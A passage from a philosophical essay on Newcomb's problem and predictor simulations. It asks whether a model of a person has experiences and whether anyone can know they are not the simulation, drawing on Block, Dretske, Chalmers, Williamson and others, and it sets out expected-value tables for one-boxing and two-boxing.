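The main objection to this is that a model only has to reach the same decision as you, and may differ from you in every other way. It needn't share your memories or your feelings about money. It could even want the opposite of what you want, if it pursued that goal so badly that it always picked what you would pick. If so, you can infer very little from a prediction's accuracy about what it is like to be the model, or whether it is like anything.

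A coin can match your decision in a single choice between two options. But the predictor needs a method that works for people whose choices depend on whether a memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. Something in her model has to stand for the memory and the pencil and affect the result in the same way, and a coin has nothing that does this. This requirement also makes the perverse agent less interesting, because its incompetence would have to cancel out its goals in every situation, and it is then hard to see what makes those its goals.

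The objection still has some force. The predictor can leave out anything that doesn't affect your choice, which might include the ache in your back and the colour of the walls. Her model may therefore have fewer experiences than you, or none.

The predicting model might also think in an unfamiliar way. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines that we meet Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. Psychologists from both planets later find that Martian minds work on quite different principles. The two kinds of mind might differ as a machine that draws inferences directly from English sentences differs from one that first translates them into a logical language. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that Martians aren't intelligent. A model that reached your decision by methods unlike yours could likewise have a mind, although you might not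 recognise much of yourself in it.

Block, however, is mainly arguing against the idea that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. His best-known example is a machine that doesn't reason. It stores every sensible typed conversation of a certain length, say an hour. Whatever you type, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as yours and prints the next line. You couldn't tell it from a person, but Block denies that it is intelligent, because he thinks any intelligence it displays belongs to the people who wrote the conversations.

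Pelczar describes a version, usually called Blockhead, that controls a whole body. Surgeons remove your brain and attach wireless devices to the cut nerves, connecting your body to a computer running an enormous collection of spreadsheets. At each moment the signals from your eyes, ears and skin arrive as a string of characters, and the computer looks for that string in the first column of the open spreadsheet. In the matching row, the second column contains the signals to send to your muscles, and the third identifies the spreadsheet to open next. With these spreadsheets, your body does exactly what it would have done if it still had your brain.

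In the room with the two boxes, Blockhead would frown over the arguments as you would and take the same boxes as you. It would do so in every possible version of the room, so it meets the requirement that the coin failed. Mainstream functionalists nevertheless say that it has no mind, because looking things up in spreadsheets is nothing like the processing in a brain. If they are right, a model can match all your decisions without having any experiences.

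Block's paper is about intelligence, so it takes a further argument to reach a conclusion about experience. Most people who deny that the machine thinks will find it easy to deny that it feels. Pelczar argues first that thinking consists in having the right inputs and outputs, and then that the laws of nature guarantee experience to anything with those inputs and outputs. For the second stage he adapts David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument, in which somebody switches you back and forth between two systems that do the same job. If your experiences changed with each switch, they would keep changing without your ever noticing, which seems absurd. This won't persuade anyone who thinks that a spreadsheet can't notice things, so his case depends heavily on the first stage.

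*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows it is unintelligent. That would preserve the view that intelligence depends on behaviour. But the paper agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent, so it doesn't support the idea that a lookup table has experiences.

Blockhead shows that the objection is right in principle, but it doesn't give the predictor a way to avoid simulating people, because somebody has to fill in the spreadsheets. Philosophers can suppose that the entries are correct, but a predictor would have to find out what you would do if the pencil broke in the first minute, or the second, or not at all. If Neal is right that she can find this out only by simulating you, she would have to simulate you once for every way things might go. Suppose your senses could receive just two different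 signals each second. Ten minutes of deliberation could then go in 2<sup>600</sup> ways, or about 10<sup>180</sup>, while the observable universe has only around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. On a functionalist view, each of those simulations would have been conscious. Nobody would be deliberating when the predictor consulted her spreadsheets, but filling them in would have produced far more ghosts than predicting you directly.

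There are also many possible models between you and the table. Someone could replace your neurons one at a time with tiny machines, then replace the machines with software, then replace parts of the software with short calculations that give the same results. Mainstream functionalists think experience is present at the start and absent at the end, but functionalism by itself doesn't determine where experience stops.

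### eva's claim about crude models

eva relies on a computational theory of mind to show that ghosts are agents, even when the model is very rough. The reason that *Decision Theory but also Ghosts* gives for accepting such a theory is that this universe seems to be purely computational, so anyone who believes that we exist has to accept one.

Even if some such theory is true, it doesn't follow that ghosts have minds. Being a computation wouldn't rule out a ghost's having a mind, but plenty of computations aren't minds. A computational theory has to include a criterion for which ones are, and eva would then have to show that a rough model of a person meets it.

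One of eva's readers denied that there are ghosts in rocks, calculators and ELIZA. None of them is a person, surely, even though a calculator computes as literally as anything does and ELIZA computes with words. As Block describes it, ELIZA looks for key words in what you type and ranks them. If you write "My father is afraid of everybody", it picks out "father" and asks what else comes to mind when you think of your father. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. People can evidently feel that they are talking to somebody even when nothing in the program could be a person.

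The same reader had a different standard for "wispy ghosts", saying that the faintest ghosts disappear where processes stop being logically entangled with us, which roughly means that their results and ours are logically linked. That standard may be useful to someone choosing between one box and two, but it doesn't tell us much about experience. Two calculators working on the same sum are fully entangled, yet neither feels anything. The chimpanzees fighting over a banana certainly have feelings, but those are the feelings of angry chimpanzees. Even if their reasoning resembles that of two governments at war, it doesn't follow that they also have a faint experience of being governments.

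eva's argument can do without experiences as long as ghosts believe that they have them, but a very crude model might not have beliefs either.

Among eva's examples, the people we imagine are the best candidates for predictions that contain experiences, because we have a whole brain to imagine them with. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons and Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen who snaps at anyone who speaks out of turn. The paper applies interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs and desires if crediting it with them is the best way to predict what it does. The Queen seems at first to meet this test, since Callum can predict her next outburst from her desire to keep order at court, and could never predict it by studying Roberta's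 neurons.

But he can predict it just as well from Roberta's psychology, because she wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about what the Queen is like. This requires two minds instead of four. It also works when someone steps out of character to argue about the rules, which the Queen's desires can't explain. Keeling and Street conclude that the characters probably aren't minds, and that their mental states are nested within those of the players.

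The same reasoning applies to the readers eva imagined while writing the post. To predict what those readers would say, you would ask what eva believes about them. Similarly, if your friend winces while imagining giving you bad news, your friend is the one who has had an unpleasant experience. Imagined people get some of their traits from whoever imagines them, and Keeling and Street note that the Queen Roberta imagines may even have Roberta's sense of humour.

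You can't predict what a thought simulation will choose from the predictor's beliefs about you, because she doesn't know what you will choose until the simulation has chosen. So by this test the simulation has its own beliefs and desires, even though the friend's mental model doesn't. The test depends on interpretationism, which Keeling and Street don't try to prove, and they don't present the test as one for consciousness. Still, it sensibly draws the boundary where the predictor's own opinions stop explaining what the model does.

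eva's readers also wondered about language models, which work by predicting text. One suspected that there were no ghosts in GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, while another called it "a super fuzzy distribution of low resolution ghosts". *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) gives a similar description, on which a language model maintains a distribution over possible characters and doesn't settle on one. Recent work gives no strong reason to think that these characters have experiences, though it doesn't exclude it. Keeling and Street argue that many of them plausibly have beliefs and desires, because unlike the Queen they have no player behind them with a psychology of her own. But they doubt that this holds for a role as thin as "You are a pirate", and they leave consciousness open. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting character is an illusion,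 since different data centres may handle successive steps of one conversation and little connects them except the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that the model passes far more information from step to step than the transcript contains. For them the strongest candidates for a mind are the model as it runs in one conversation and the personas it adopts, but they don't claim that any of these is conscious. If a language model did have experiences, they might not be the character's. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites an argument by Simon that they would belong to the underlying computation, and not automatically to the character it voices. Nor is a character's talk of its feelings good evidence, because, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, a language model learned to produce the signs of pain by imitating creatures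 that were in pain. A language model that imitated you would therefore say that it was conscious whether or not it was.

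## Whether having experiences shows that you are real

If you would claim to be conscious, an accurate model of you will claim it too, whether or not the model has any experiences. To prove that they are the real person in front of the two boxes, most people would start by pointing to their experiences. eva thinks that neither this nor anything else can prove it.

### The ghost can use your argument too

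The claim in *Decision Theory but also Ghosts* depends on eva's standard that a valid argument must lead whoever uses it to the truth, at least on average. An accurate model of you would make the same argument that it is real and be wrong, so the argument doesn't meet the standard.

Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the person or the ghost, and then an argument convinces you that you are the person. How far this should change your estimate depends on how much more likely the argument was to convince the person than the ghost. If the model is perfectly accurate, the argument was equally likely to convince either, so you should stay at 50 per cent. If the argument was certain to convince the person but had only a 90 per cent chance of convincing the ghost, you should move to 1/1.9, or about 53 per cent. So eva's claim is strictly true only of perfect models, but even with a good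 model, being convinced is only weak evidence that you are the person.

eva's best example is the secret password. Suppose yours is "potato", and you meet eva, who may have predicted you. You reason that only the real you could know the password, that you do know it, and that you must therefore be real. Meanwhile, the version of you in eva's head has chosen "walrus". It reasons that only the real person could know the password, that it knows the password is "walrus", and that it must therefore be real. It then feels safe to betray eva, so eva correctly expects you to do the same.

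eva didn't have to guess "potato", because your conclusion doesn't depend on which word you chose. If your behaviour did depend on the word, eva could estimate how likely you were to choose each one and what you would do next.

The mistake is in the step where you claim to know the password. You know only that a certain word comes to mind when you try to recall it, and the same is true of the ghost. To check that it is the right word, you would have to compare it with a record that the real person made. A sealed envelope in your pocket wouldn't help, because a model of you would have a model envelope containing whatever word it remembered writing.

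Being hard to understand doesn't help either. Some of the people eva imagines believe, as you might, that eva can't imagine them accurately because their way of thinking is beyond eva. They betray eva because they expect to get away with it. eva then puts less trust in real people who seem to think that way, so the belief hurts them.

eva also tried to predict how readers would respond to the post. Only 21 per cent of the imagined readers accepted that they might be imaginary, which eva called pretty low accuracy, given that they all were.

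### Being deceived and not being deceived

A well-known reply to arguments of this kind is that even though dead people can't tell that they are dead, it doesn't follow that living people can't tell that they are alive. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this point about dreams in 1978, and *Dreams, agency, and judgement* (Soteriou, 2017) discusses it. Williams pointed out that being able to tell that you are awake whenever you are awake is a separate ability from being able to tell that you are dreaming whenever you are dreaming, so you could have the first without the second. In the same way, a sober person can easily judge that they are sober, even though a very drunk person may be unable to judge that they are drunk.

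eva's standard for arguments ignores this difference. By that standard nobody has a valid argument that they are sober, because plenty of drunk people would use the same argument and be wrong.

But Williams's explanation of why the dreamer fails doesn't fit every ghost. He listed reasons why someone might be unable to tell what state they are in. A dead person doesn't exist to judge anything. A person in dreamless sleep exists but isn't consciously doing anything. A person on certain drugs can't come to any conclusions, or can't come to rational ones. He thought dreaming was like being drugged or very drunk. He found it implausible that dreamers reason perfectly well and are merely misled by their experience.

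eva's crude model, with its line of code that returns "yes", is worse off than a drunk, because it never weighs any evidence. But a good thought simulation reasons as well as you do, since otherwise it would predict you badly. What Williams found implausible about dreamers is simply true of the simulation. His reply might still work if simulations have no experiences. The simulation would then be more like somebody in dreamless sleep, and you would have something that it lacks.

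The philosopher Ernest Sosa went further than Williams. He thinks that dreaming is a kind of imagining, so people who dream that they believe something don't really believe it. Nobody can then falsely believe that they are awake, and Sosa concludes that "I am awake" is as secure as "I think". One could say the same about ghosts. If a prediction only represents somebody as having beliefs, as a novel does, then no ghost believes anything, so you can't be a ghost who falsely believes that you are real.

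Soteriou objects that Sosa's theory of dreams would have to be not just true but obviously true, and you would have to be able to see this just by thinking about it. That is a lot to ask of a theory of dreams, and even more of a theory about what goes on inside predictors. He also worries that Sosa can't explain why dreams seem to raise a sceptical problem when dreamless sleep doesn't.

Williamson (2014), in *Knowledge First*, gives a more general version of Williams's reply. He compares an ordinary person who knows that she has hands with a brain in a vat, to which everything appears the same. He thinks your evidence consists of the facts you know. The person's evidence therefore includes the fact that she has hands, while the brain's doesn't, because it has no hands. The brain has less evidence than she does, even though it can't tell. He says that the brain has a good excuse for believing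 that it has hands but no justification. Many philosophers disagree and say that the two are equally justified, although only the person is right.

If he is right, the calculation about being convinced left out some evidence. It counted only the fact that an argument had convinced you, which may well be true of a ghost too. A real person who knows that she is real has better evidence than that.

Williamson also attacks the principle that two people are equally justified whenever they can't tell their situations apart. In a long row of paint samples running from red to orange in tiny steps, nobody can tell any sample from the next. If the principle were true, you would be exactly as justified in believing each sample was red as in believing its neighbour was, and so as justified in calling the orange one red as the red one, which is absurd. eva could adopt a weaker principle, that people are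 equally justified when everything appears exactly the same to them. This argument doesn't refute that principle, and a very good thought simulation might meet its condition. Williamson replies that without the original principle, there is no good reason to tie justification so closely to appearances.

Williamson assumes that the person knows she has hands, and a sceptic will complain about this. But he and Williams need to show only that the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that somebody else is deceived, and they do. They leave open what a real person in front of the boxes knows that the ghost doesn't.

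### Descartes and Hamlet

Descartes looked for a belief that even an all-powerful deceiver couldn't make false. In the *Meditations* (1641), he supposes that there is no sky, no earth, and no minds or bodies, and asks whether it follows that he doesn't exist either. Kallay's *"To be or not to be" and "Cogito, ergo sum"* quotes his answer that if he convinced himself of something, then he certainly existed. This argument is called the cogito, from the Latin for "I think, therefore I am". eva heard it as a child and wasn't impressed, reasoning that a person might be wrong to think their thinking proves they exist, and might not exist.

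The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka raised a related difficulty in 1962, when he remarked that Hamlet thought many things and asked whether it follows that Hamlet existed. McGinn makes a similar point about Sherlock Holmes in *Existence and the Cogito*. We are quite certain that Holmes is a detective and that he thinks, but he doesn't exist. So a thing can apparently think without existing, and the cogito doesn't rule out that you are like Holmes.

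Hintikka himself thought the cogito works more like a performance than an inference from thinking to existing. *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"* (1972) explains that he called sentences such as "I do not exist" self-defeating because uttering one shows that it is false. When Mark Twain denied reports of his own death, he didn't need any evidence beyond the denial. Kallay finds the objections to this account by Kenny and Feldman convincing.

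McGinn suggests instead that real thoughts need a real thinker. Holmes's thoughts are as fictional as he is, and he would have to be real to have real thoughts, just as he would to have real indigestion. McGinn doesn't think this makes the cogito certain, because it depends on the claim that thoughts must belong to something, and one could hold that there are thoughts but no self that has them. On that view, inferring a self from thoughts would be like mistaking a distant swarm of bees for one large animal.

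Both solutions explain why Hamlet shouldn't worry you. Shakespeare wrote Hamlet's lines and actors speak them, but Hamlet never says or thinks anything. A thought simulation, however, does reason, and on a functionalist view it is right when it concludes that it exists. So you can use the cogito to show that you aren't a story character, but a thought simulation could use it to show the same about itself.

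### How do you know that you are conscious?

If ghosts had no experiences, you could argue that you are having experiences and are therefore not a ghost. This argument fails if Neal is right that a good enough simulation would be conscious. Even if he is wrong and predictions contain no experiences at all, you still need to know that you are having some.

In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, Dretske takes it for granted that you know you are not a zombie, but he is puzzled about how you know it. You know that there is beer in the fridge because you look inside and see the bottle. But you can't learn from the bottle that you are seeing it, because the bottle stays the same when you close your eyes. Similarly, you can feel the difference between glass and sandpaper, but not between feeling glass and not feeling it. Sensing your balance or your tired muscles doesn't help either, because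 you learn from this about your body, and zombies have bodies too.

You might reply that pain is different, because bottles can exist when nobody sees them but there are no pains that nobody feels, so anyone who is in pain isn't a zombie. Dretske answers with an invented word, "crock", which means a rock that you are looking at. If you were a zombie there would be no crocks, because you wouldn't see any rocks. But you can't use crocks to prove that you aren't a zombie, because they look exactly like rocks, and to know that something is a crock you must already know that you see it. He thinks that pains are similar. If you take away your awareness of a pain, what is left is something he calls protopain, which may just be the damage that the pain makes you aware of. A zombie could have protopain in its tooth, so you need some way of knowing that what you have in your own tooth is pain rather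 than protopain, and Dretske can't find one.

He is also not satisfied with the answer that you know by introspection. He agrees that you do, but only because "introspection" is our word for however we know our own minds. *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing* argues that you can know what you think without knowing, in the same way, that you think it. Three-year-olds are the authorities on what they believe, and you can find out by asking them. But they don't yet have the concept of belief, so they can't know that they believe anything.

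Dretske mentions Joseph Levine, who says he knows he has experiences by having them, but has no idea how this works. Ramm (2024), in *How to Know That You're Not a Zombie*, borrows the view that awareness is "self-luminous" from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy. This view is meant to explain how you can know directly that you are aware, even though you never find your awareness among the things you are aware of.

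Some people who heard Dretske present an early draft proposed a simpler answer. If zombies have no beliefs, anyone who believes that they aren't a zombie is right, so the belief is perfectly reliable. Dretske doesn't think that reliability is enough for knowledge. If some chemical is necessary for life, nobody can falsely believe that their body contains it, but people who have never studied chemistry don't know that it does just because they believe it. He also points out that the answer works only if zombies have no beliefs. The belief that you have beliefs guarantees its own truth, but if a creature could have beliefs without experiences, it could wrongly believe that it had experiences.

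### What a creature without experiences would say

David Chalmers, who popularized the philosophical zombie, describes a zombie twin of himself. The twin is awake, pays attention to things and reports on its internal states. Its brain moves its mouth just as his does, so it says that it is conscious.

Zombies, by definition, say that they have experiences. *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* argues that creatures without experiences would come to say this even if it weren't part of their definition. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) The thought experiment starts with zombies who can do whatever humans can do, but it doesn't assume that they talk about qualia. Someone shows one of them a rose and asks how it knows that the rose is red.

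- It can't tell you about the light-sensitive cells in its eye, because it may never have studied biology.
- It won't say that its mouth just moved, because it can tell the difference between speaking and having a spasm.
- So it will say that it received some visual information. There must be a great deal of this, because it can draw the rose, and the information is probably laid out like a picture.
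- The colours in the picture can't be number codes. If you showed a human a grid of colour codes for a tenth of a second, they couldn't tell you what it depicted, and this zombie has only human abilities.
- So each point in the picture must immediately strike the zombie as having a certain colour, in a way that it can't analyse any further.

People who talk about the redness of red are saying much the same thing. The post's author finds this confusing and admits that it doesn't explain why we so obviously have experiences.

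If the argument is right, a model of you could sincerely claim to be conscious even if nobody programmed it to. A predictor needs the model to make this claim only if the claim affects what you choose, as it does for anyone who takes both boxes on the grounds that they are having experiences.

One could still deny that the model believes what it says. *Zombie Philosophers* (2005) holds that zombies have no beliefs at all. Chalmers makes a more limited claim in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*. He thinks that in the most basic beliefs about experiences, the experience is itself part of the belief, so his zombie twin, which has no experiences, can't share those beliefs. But even if only you have the real belief, the model has some state that leads from the same inputs to the same words and the same choice, and eva can restate the argument in terms of that state.

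### eva's reply

A reader of *Decision Theory but also Ghosts* objected that the argument assumes ghosts have qualia, which the reader found dubious. eva denied assuming this.

1. When you offer your experiences as proof that you aren't a ghost, you rely on your first-order belief that you are having them.
2. An accurate model of you has this belief too, since the belief affects what you do.
3. The model can have the belief without having any experiences.
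4. The belief can therefore be false, so the fact that you have it doesn't prove that you aren't a ghost.
5. You can therefore be unsure whether you are a ghost, because you can be unsure whether your belief about your experiences is accurate. eva says openly that this contradicts "I think, therefore I am".

This means eva doesn't have to decide whether ghosts are conscious. If they are, being conscious doesn't show that you aren't a ghost. If they aren't, eva's argument depends on whether you could be wrong about having experiences.

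### Whether you can doubt your own experience

The reader thought that you couldn't be wrong about whether you have qualia, and said that anyone who thinks they might not have them by definition doesn't. eva asked how a little doubt could make someone's entire conscious life disappear, and eva is surely right about this. A philosopher who comes to doubt that she has ever felt pain will still feel it when she stubs her toe.

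The reader then made the better point that you can doubt the concept of qualia without being able to doubt your own qualia. You might decide that the concept is muddled, or that every theory of consciousness is wrong, but it's hard to see how you could have a bad toothache and seriously wonder whether anything hurts.

On this view, your evidence is the toothache, not your belief that you have one. An unconscious ghost might share that belief without having a toothache. Williamson says something similar about hands, although he wouldn't give experiences any special status. He sees no good reason to believe that we are fully acquainted with how things appear to us, and he mostly gets confused when he tries to introspect appearances.

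A commenter on *Zombie Philosophers* asked how his belief that he is conscious could be justified if his zombie twin's isn't, since they arrived at it by the same process. If an experience such as a toothache is itself evidence for the belief, then the commenter has evidence that his twin lacks. Chalmers says something like this. According to Dretske, Chalmers thinks there is something "intrinsically" epistemic about having an experience, so that having it already gives you a reason to believe you have it. Dretske allows that this may be true, but says it doesn't explain how the experience makes you aware that you are having it.

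Illusionists would object to the toothache as well. Keith Frankish, the best-known of them, thinks that experiences only seem to have private, indescribable qualities, because introspection misrepresents what is going on in our brains. On his view, you are wrong about qualia in the way that eva says the ghost is wrong. He accepts that you have toothaches, in the sense of states that bother you and send you to the dentist, but he would expect a detailed simulation of you to have states that play the same role. Replying that you at least seem to have qualia wouldn't help, because for Frankish this just means that your brain represents you as having them, and the simulation represents itself in the same way.

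eva's argument doesn't require illusionism. eva needs the belief in qualia to be false only of ghosts, whereas Frankish thinks it is false of everyone. If you reject illusionism, as most philosophers do, then the reader has a good case. A conscious person has evidence that an unconscious ghost lacks, and the ghost's mistake doesn't take that evidence away.

### Benja's case for trusting your experience

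Benja reached a similar conclusion about l-zombies, the possible people whose programs nobody ever runs. Suppose the universe is so small that only a tiny fraction of possible people exist. If you refused to treat your own experience as evidence, you would have to conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie.

Benja rejects the argument that your world is more likely to be real because it seems to follow simple laws. We don't know the exact laws, Benja says, and a possible person in a messy simulation that nobody runs could also remember seeing evidence of simple laws. Even if the real laws are simple, you need some reason to think that they would produce you. Your only reason is that you exist, which you have refused to use as evidence.

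Benja couldn't accept this and protested, "I actually have conscious experiences." An l-zombie version of Benja would make the same protest and be wrong. Benja then realised that this might be acceptable. If everybody reasons "I think, therefore I am", many l-zombies reach a false conclusion, but all the actual people reach a true one. No l-zombie experiences its false conclusion, so anybody who consciously has the thought is right. Benja provisionally endorses the reasoning on these grounds but is still uncomfortable with it. It is odd that a program can explain everything you say about being conscious if actually being conscious takes something more.

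Benja defends a way of reasoning by looking at what happens to the people who are conscious when they use it. You don't have to find out first whether you are one of them. An l-zombie probably doesn't reach any conclusions, because nothing runs it. The defence also works for a model that runs without having experiences, because nobody experiences the error when the model computes something false. The defence doesn't work for conscious ghosts, because if a thought simulation is conscious, somebody has the false thought that the predictor has already filled the box.

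The defence also assumes that the l-zombies' mistakes do no harm. That is usually true, because what a nonexistent person would do has no effect unless a predictor bases her actions on it. Benja's example is a version of counterfactual mugging, in which the predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands one way, treats you according to what you would have done if it had landed the other way. The version of you who sees the other result may never exist, but its choice can still affect the world. The same program determines your choice whichever way the coin lands. Benja concludes that you shouldn't base your choice on the reasoning that you are conscious and so the coin must have landed the way you see.

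But Benja thinks you may still reason like this about what the world is like, and even about how to feel. In the example, the correct choice dooms humanity if the coin really landed the way you see, but saves it in the far more likely case that the coin landed the other way. Benja advises making that choice and being deeply sad about it, even though you have probably saved everyone, because the only version of you who would actually feel any cheer lives in the doomed world.

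### A true belief that costs money

Newcomb's problem also shows that knowing you are real may not settle what you should choose. Suppose the predictor uses a detailed model that has no experiences, and Nora knows this. She notices the smell of the carpet and an ache in her shoulder. She reasons that she is having experiences and the model isn't, so she isn't the model. The predictor has therefore already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and Nora will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Her rule is to take both boxes whenever she notices that she is having experiences.

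Earlier that day, the predictor ran the model. The model processed a simulated carpet and a simulated shoulder, produced the words "I am having experiences", went through the rest of Nora's reasoning and output "both boxes". The predictor therefore left the opaque box empty, so Nora goes home with $1,000. Everything Nora concluded was true, even though the same reasoning led to a false conclusion in the model.

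Her friend Olga has similar experiences and is just as sure that she is real, but Olga's rule is to take one box whatever she notices. The predictor's model of Olga takes one box, and Olga gets $1,000,000.

Nora would have done best with a rule that depended on whether she was actually having experiences, not on whether she noticed or believed she was. Her unconscious model would then have taken one box while she took both.

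| Rule | The model takes | The person takes | The person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both if you notice that you are having experiences | Both | Both | $1,000 |
| Take one whatever you notice | One | One | $1,000,000 |
| Take both if you really are having experiences, otherwise take one | One | Both | $1,001,000 |

Nobody can follow the rule in the bottom row if the predictor is accurate. For Nora to follow a rule, something in her thinking has to trigger it, and an accurate model contains something that corresponds to that trigger and leads to the same choice. This is true even if consciousness has physical effects of its own. If Nora's experiences somehow pushed her neurons towards taking both boxes, a model that left out this effect would mispredict her choice, so a predictor with a good record must represent it in some way.

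So Nora's experiences may entitle her to believe that she is real. But she can't make her choice depend on being real, only on what she and the model have in common.

A follower of CDT will say that Nora did nothing wrong, because the opaque box was already empty and she would have gone home with nothing if she had taken it alone. This is a problem for eva, who wants agents to reason causally and to take one box because they might be ghosts. If Nora's experience makes her certain that she isn't a ghost, she no longer has that reason, and under causal reasoning she should take both boxes. Under FDT or updateless reasoning she should still take one, because neither requires her to doubt that she is real. So eva has to say either that the ghost might be conscious too or that Nora's experience leaves her with some doubt that she is real. A small doubt would be enough, since a million dollars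 is at stake against a thousand.

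## How likely it is that you are the prediction, and what that does to a choice

A follower of CDT who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. How likely she must think it is that she is the simulation, for one-boxing to be the better choice, depends on the sums in the boxes. In Newcomb's problem, a very small probability is enough.

Aaronson's 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* helped to introduce this argument. FQxI's *Outside the Box* credits the argument to Aaronson and Neal, among others, and sums it up as advice to always assume you are the simulation. One of the first readers to comment on Aaronson's post objected that it assumes a predictor has to emulate you completely.

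That is stronger than the argument requires. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and either way you want the real person to do well. Taking one box gains the real person $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and loses them $1,000 if you are the real person, so on average it comes out $499,500 ahead.

The answer stays the same at much lower credences. If *c* is your credence that you are the simulation, the two choices are equally good when *c* × $1,000,000 = (1 − *c*) × $1,000, so the break-even credence is 1 in 1,001. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 should still take one box, because its expected payoff is one dollar higher.

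The break-even credence rises with the sum in the transparent box:

| Transparent box holds | Break-even credence that you are the simulation |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 101 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 11 |
| $500,000 | 1 in 3 |

With the usual amounts, you can be almost certain that simulations have no experiences and still have a causal reason to take one box. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that the predictor's simulation is conscious, and that if it is, you are as likely to be the simulation as the real person. You should then think there is a 0.5 per cent chance that you are the simulation, and the expected payoff from taking one box is $4,005 higher than from taking both. Nora took both boxes because she was having experiences, but to justify that choice she would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure that the model had none.

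### What the other you does

Neal sets out the payoffs for four situations. You are either the real person or the simulation, and the other one takes either one box or both. The real person gets all the money.

| | You are real, and the simulation took one box | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are the simulation, and the real person will take one box | You are the simulation, and the real person will take both |
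|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

In the original problem, taking both boxes was better whatever the predictor had done, but here it is better only if you are real. The bottom row also shows that the advantage of taking one box doesn't depend on what the other you does. For a follower of CDT, that advantage is therefore $499,500 however accurate the predictor is.

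A follower of EDT also takes one box, but she calculates a larger advantage, $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy, because she treats her choice as evidence about what the other version of her chooses. With a nearly perfect predictor, her figure is about twice the CDT figure. The two figures are consistent because there are two of her, and if both take one box, each contributes $499,500 to the total.

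Neal thinks this weakens the case for EDT. If only a thought simulation could make the predictor almost never wrong, a follower of CDT would take one box too. Many people feel that one box must be right with such a predictor, but this would then not count against CDT.

Neal notes in a footnote that there may be no real participant and no money, and that the whole scene may exist only in the simulation. He says this worry would be a major one in reality, but he sets it aside. The possibility lowers the stakes but doesn't change which choice is better, because if there is no real participant, neither choice earns anybody anything. Suppose you are 98 per cent sure that nobody real is involved, and divide the other 2 per cent equally between being the real person and being a simulation that determines what goes in a real box. Taking one box is still better by $9,990 on average.

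### When nobody simulates you

If the predictor works from statistics, Neal thinks you should take both boxes. Many people find this hard to accept, because those who take one box usually leave as millionaires. He approaches the problem through a simpler case where the predictor makes one prediction for everybody.

Suppose she has studied the adults of Toronto and found out what most of them would do. If most would take one box, she puts $1,000,000 in every opaque box in the city. Otherwise she leaves them all empty. You know that 80 per cent would make the same choice, but not which choice that is. If you consider yourself a typical Torontonian, your choice is evidence of what the majority would choose. If you take one box, you should be 80 per cent confident that the opaque box is full, and if you take both, you should be 80 per cent confident that it is empty. A follower of EDT therefore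 takes one box. But all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than everyone who takes one.

Neal argues that the same reasoning applies when the predictor sorts people into categories. Your upbringing and the books you have read may have influenced both your choice and the choices of the people she studied. He thinks you would clearly do better to take both boxes if you knew exactly what these influences were. Since this is true whatever they are, he concludes that you should also take both when you don't know them.

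The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this last step. He argues that your choice is a symptom of what is in the box only until you learn what the influences are, so choosing before you learn this and choosing afterwards are different problems and can have different solutions.

Neal replies with a version of the smoking case in which the lesion affects which decision theory people follow. Everyone has the same craving, so the craving doesn't tell you whether you have the lesion. A follower of evidential decision theory would apparently pay for a test and then smoke whatever the result, which Neal finds clearly irrational. His argument will persuade people who already find causal reasoning natural in the smoking case, but Ahmed can reply that the test changes what your choice is evidence for.

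Neal treats an unconscious model like a prediction from statistics, so he would take both boxes in that case too. He doesn't consider what to do if you merely suspect that the predictor simulates people. With these payoffs, a slight suspicion is enough to make CDT favour one box. Suppose a predictor tells you that she uses people's library records, but you think there is a 1 in 100 chance that she secretly runs conscious simulations. Your credence that you are a simulation is then the same half of 1 per cent, which is high enough. CDT would favour both boxes only if you were more than about 99.8 per cent sure that she really used library records. It is easy to be that sure today, because nobody can simulate a person's thoughts, but it would be harder if some people could.

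### Three imperfect simulations

Suppose that an imprecise predictor runs three simulations of you and goes with the majority. There are then four of you, and if you are equally likely to be any of them, the chance that you are a simulation is three in four. But a simulation's choice affects the prediction only if the other two disagree, which never happens if all of you always take one box. So the high chance of being a simulation may not strengthen the case for taking one box, though it seems to.

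Neal shows that the best policy is then to randomise. Suppose you and each simulation take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The real person gains an average of about 17 cents from occasionally picking up the extra $1,000. But very rarely, two or more of the simulations will take both boxes and leave the opaque box empty, which costs an average of about 8 cents. The net gain over always taking one box is about 8 cents. Neal acknowledges that this is a small amount, but he thinks it refutes the idea that you and your simulations are a single person who must always make the same choice.

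His formula also implies that you should take both boxes if you expect all your other instances to do so. In that case the other simulations won't disagree with each other, so your choice won't affect the prediction, and taking both boxes gets you more if you are the real person. If all four of you reason like this, the real person gets only $1,000. So even a follower of CDT who thinks she is very probably a simulation has no reason to take one box unless she also thinks her choice might affect the prediction.

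### Halfing and thirding

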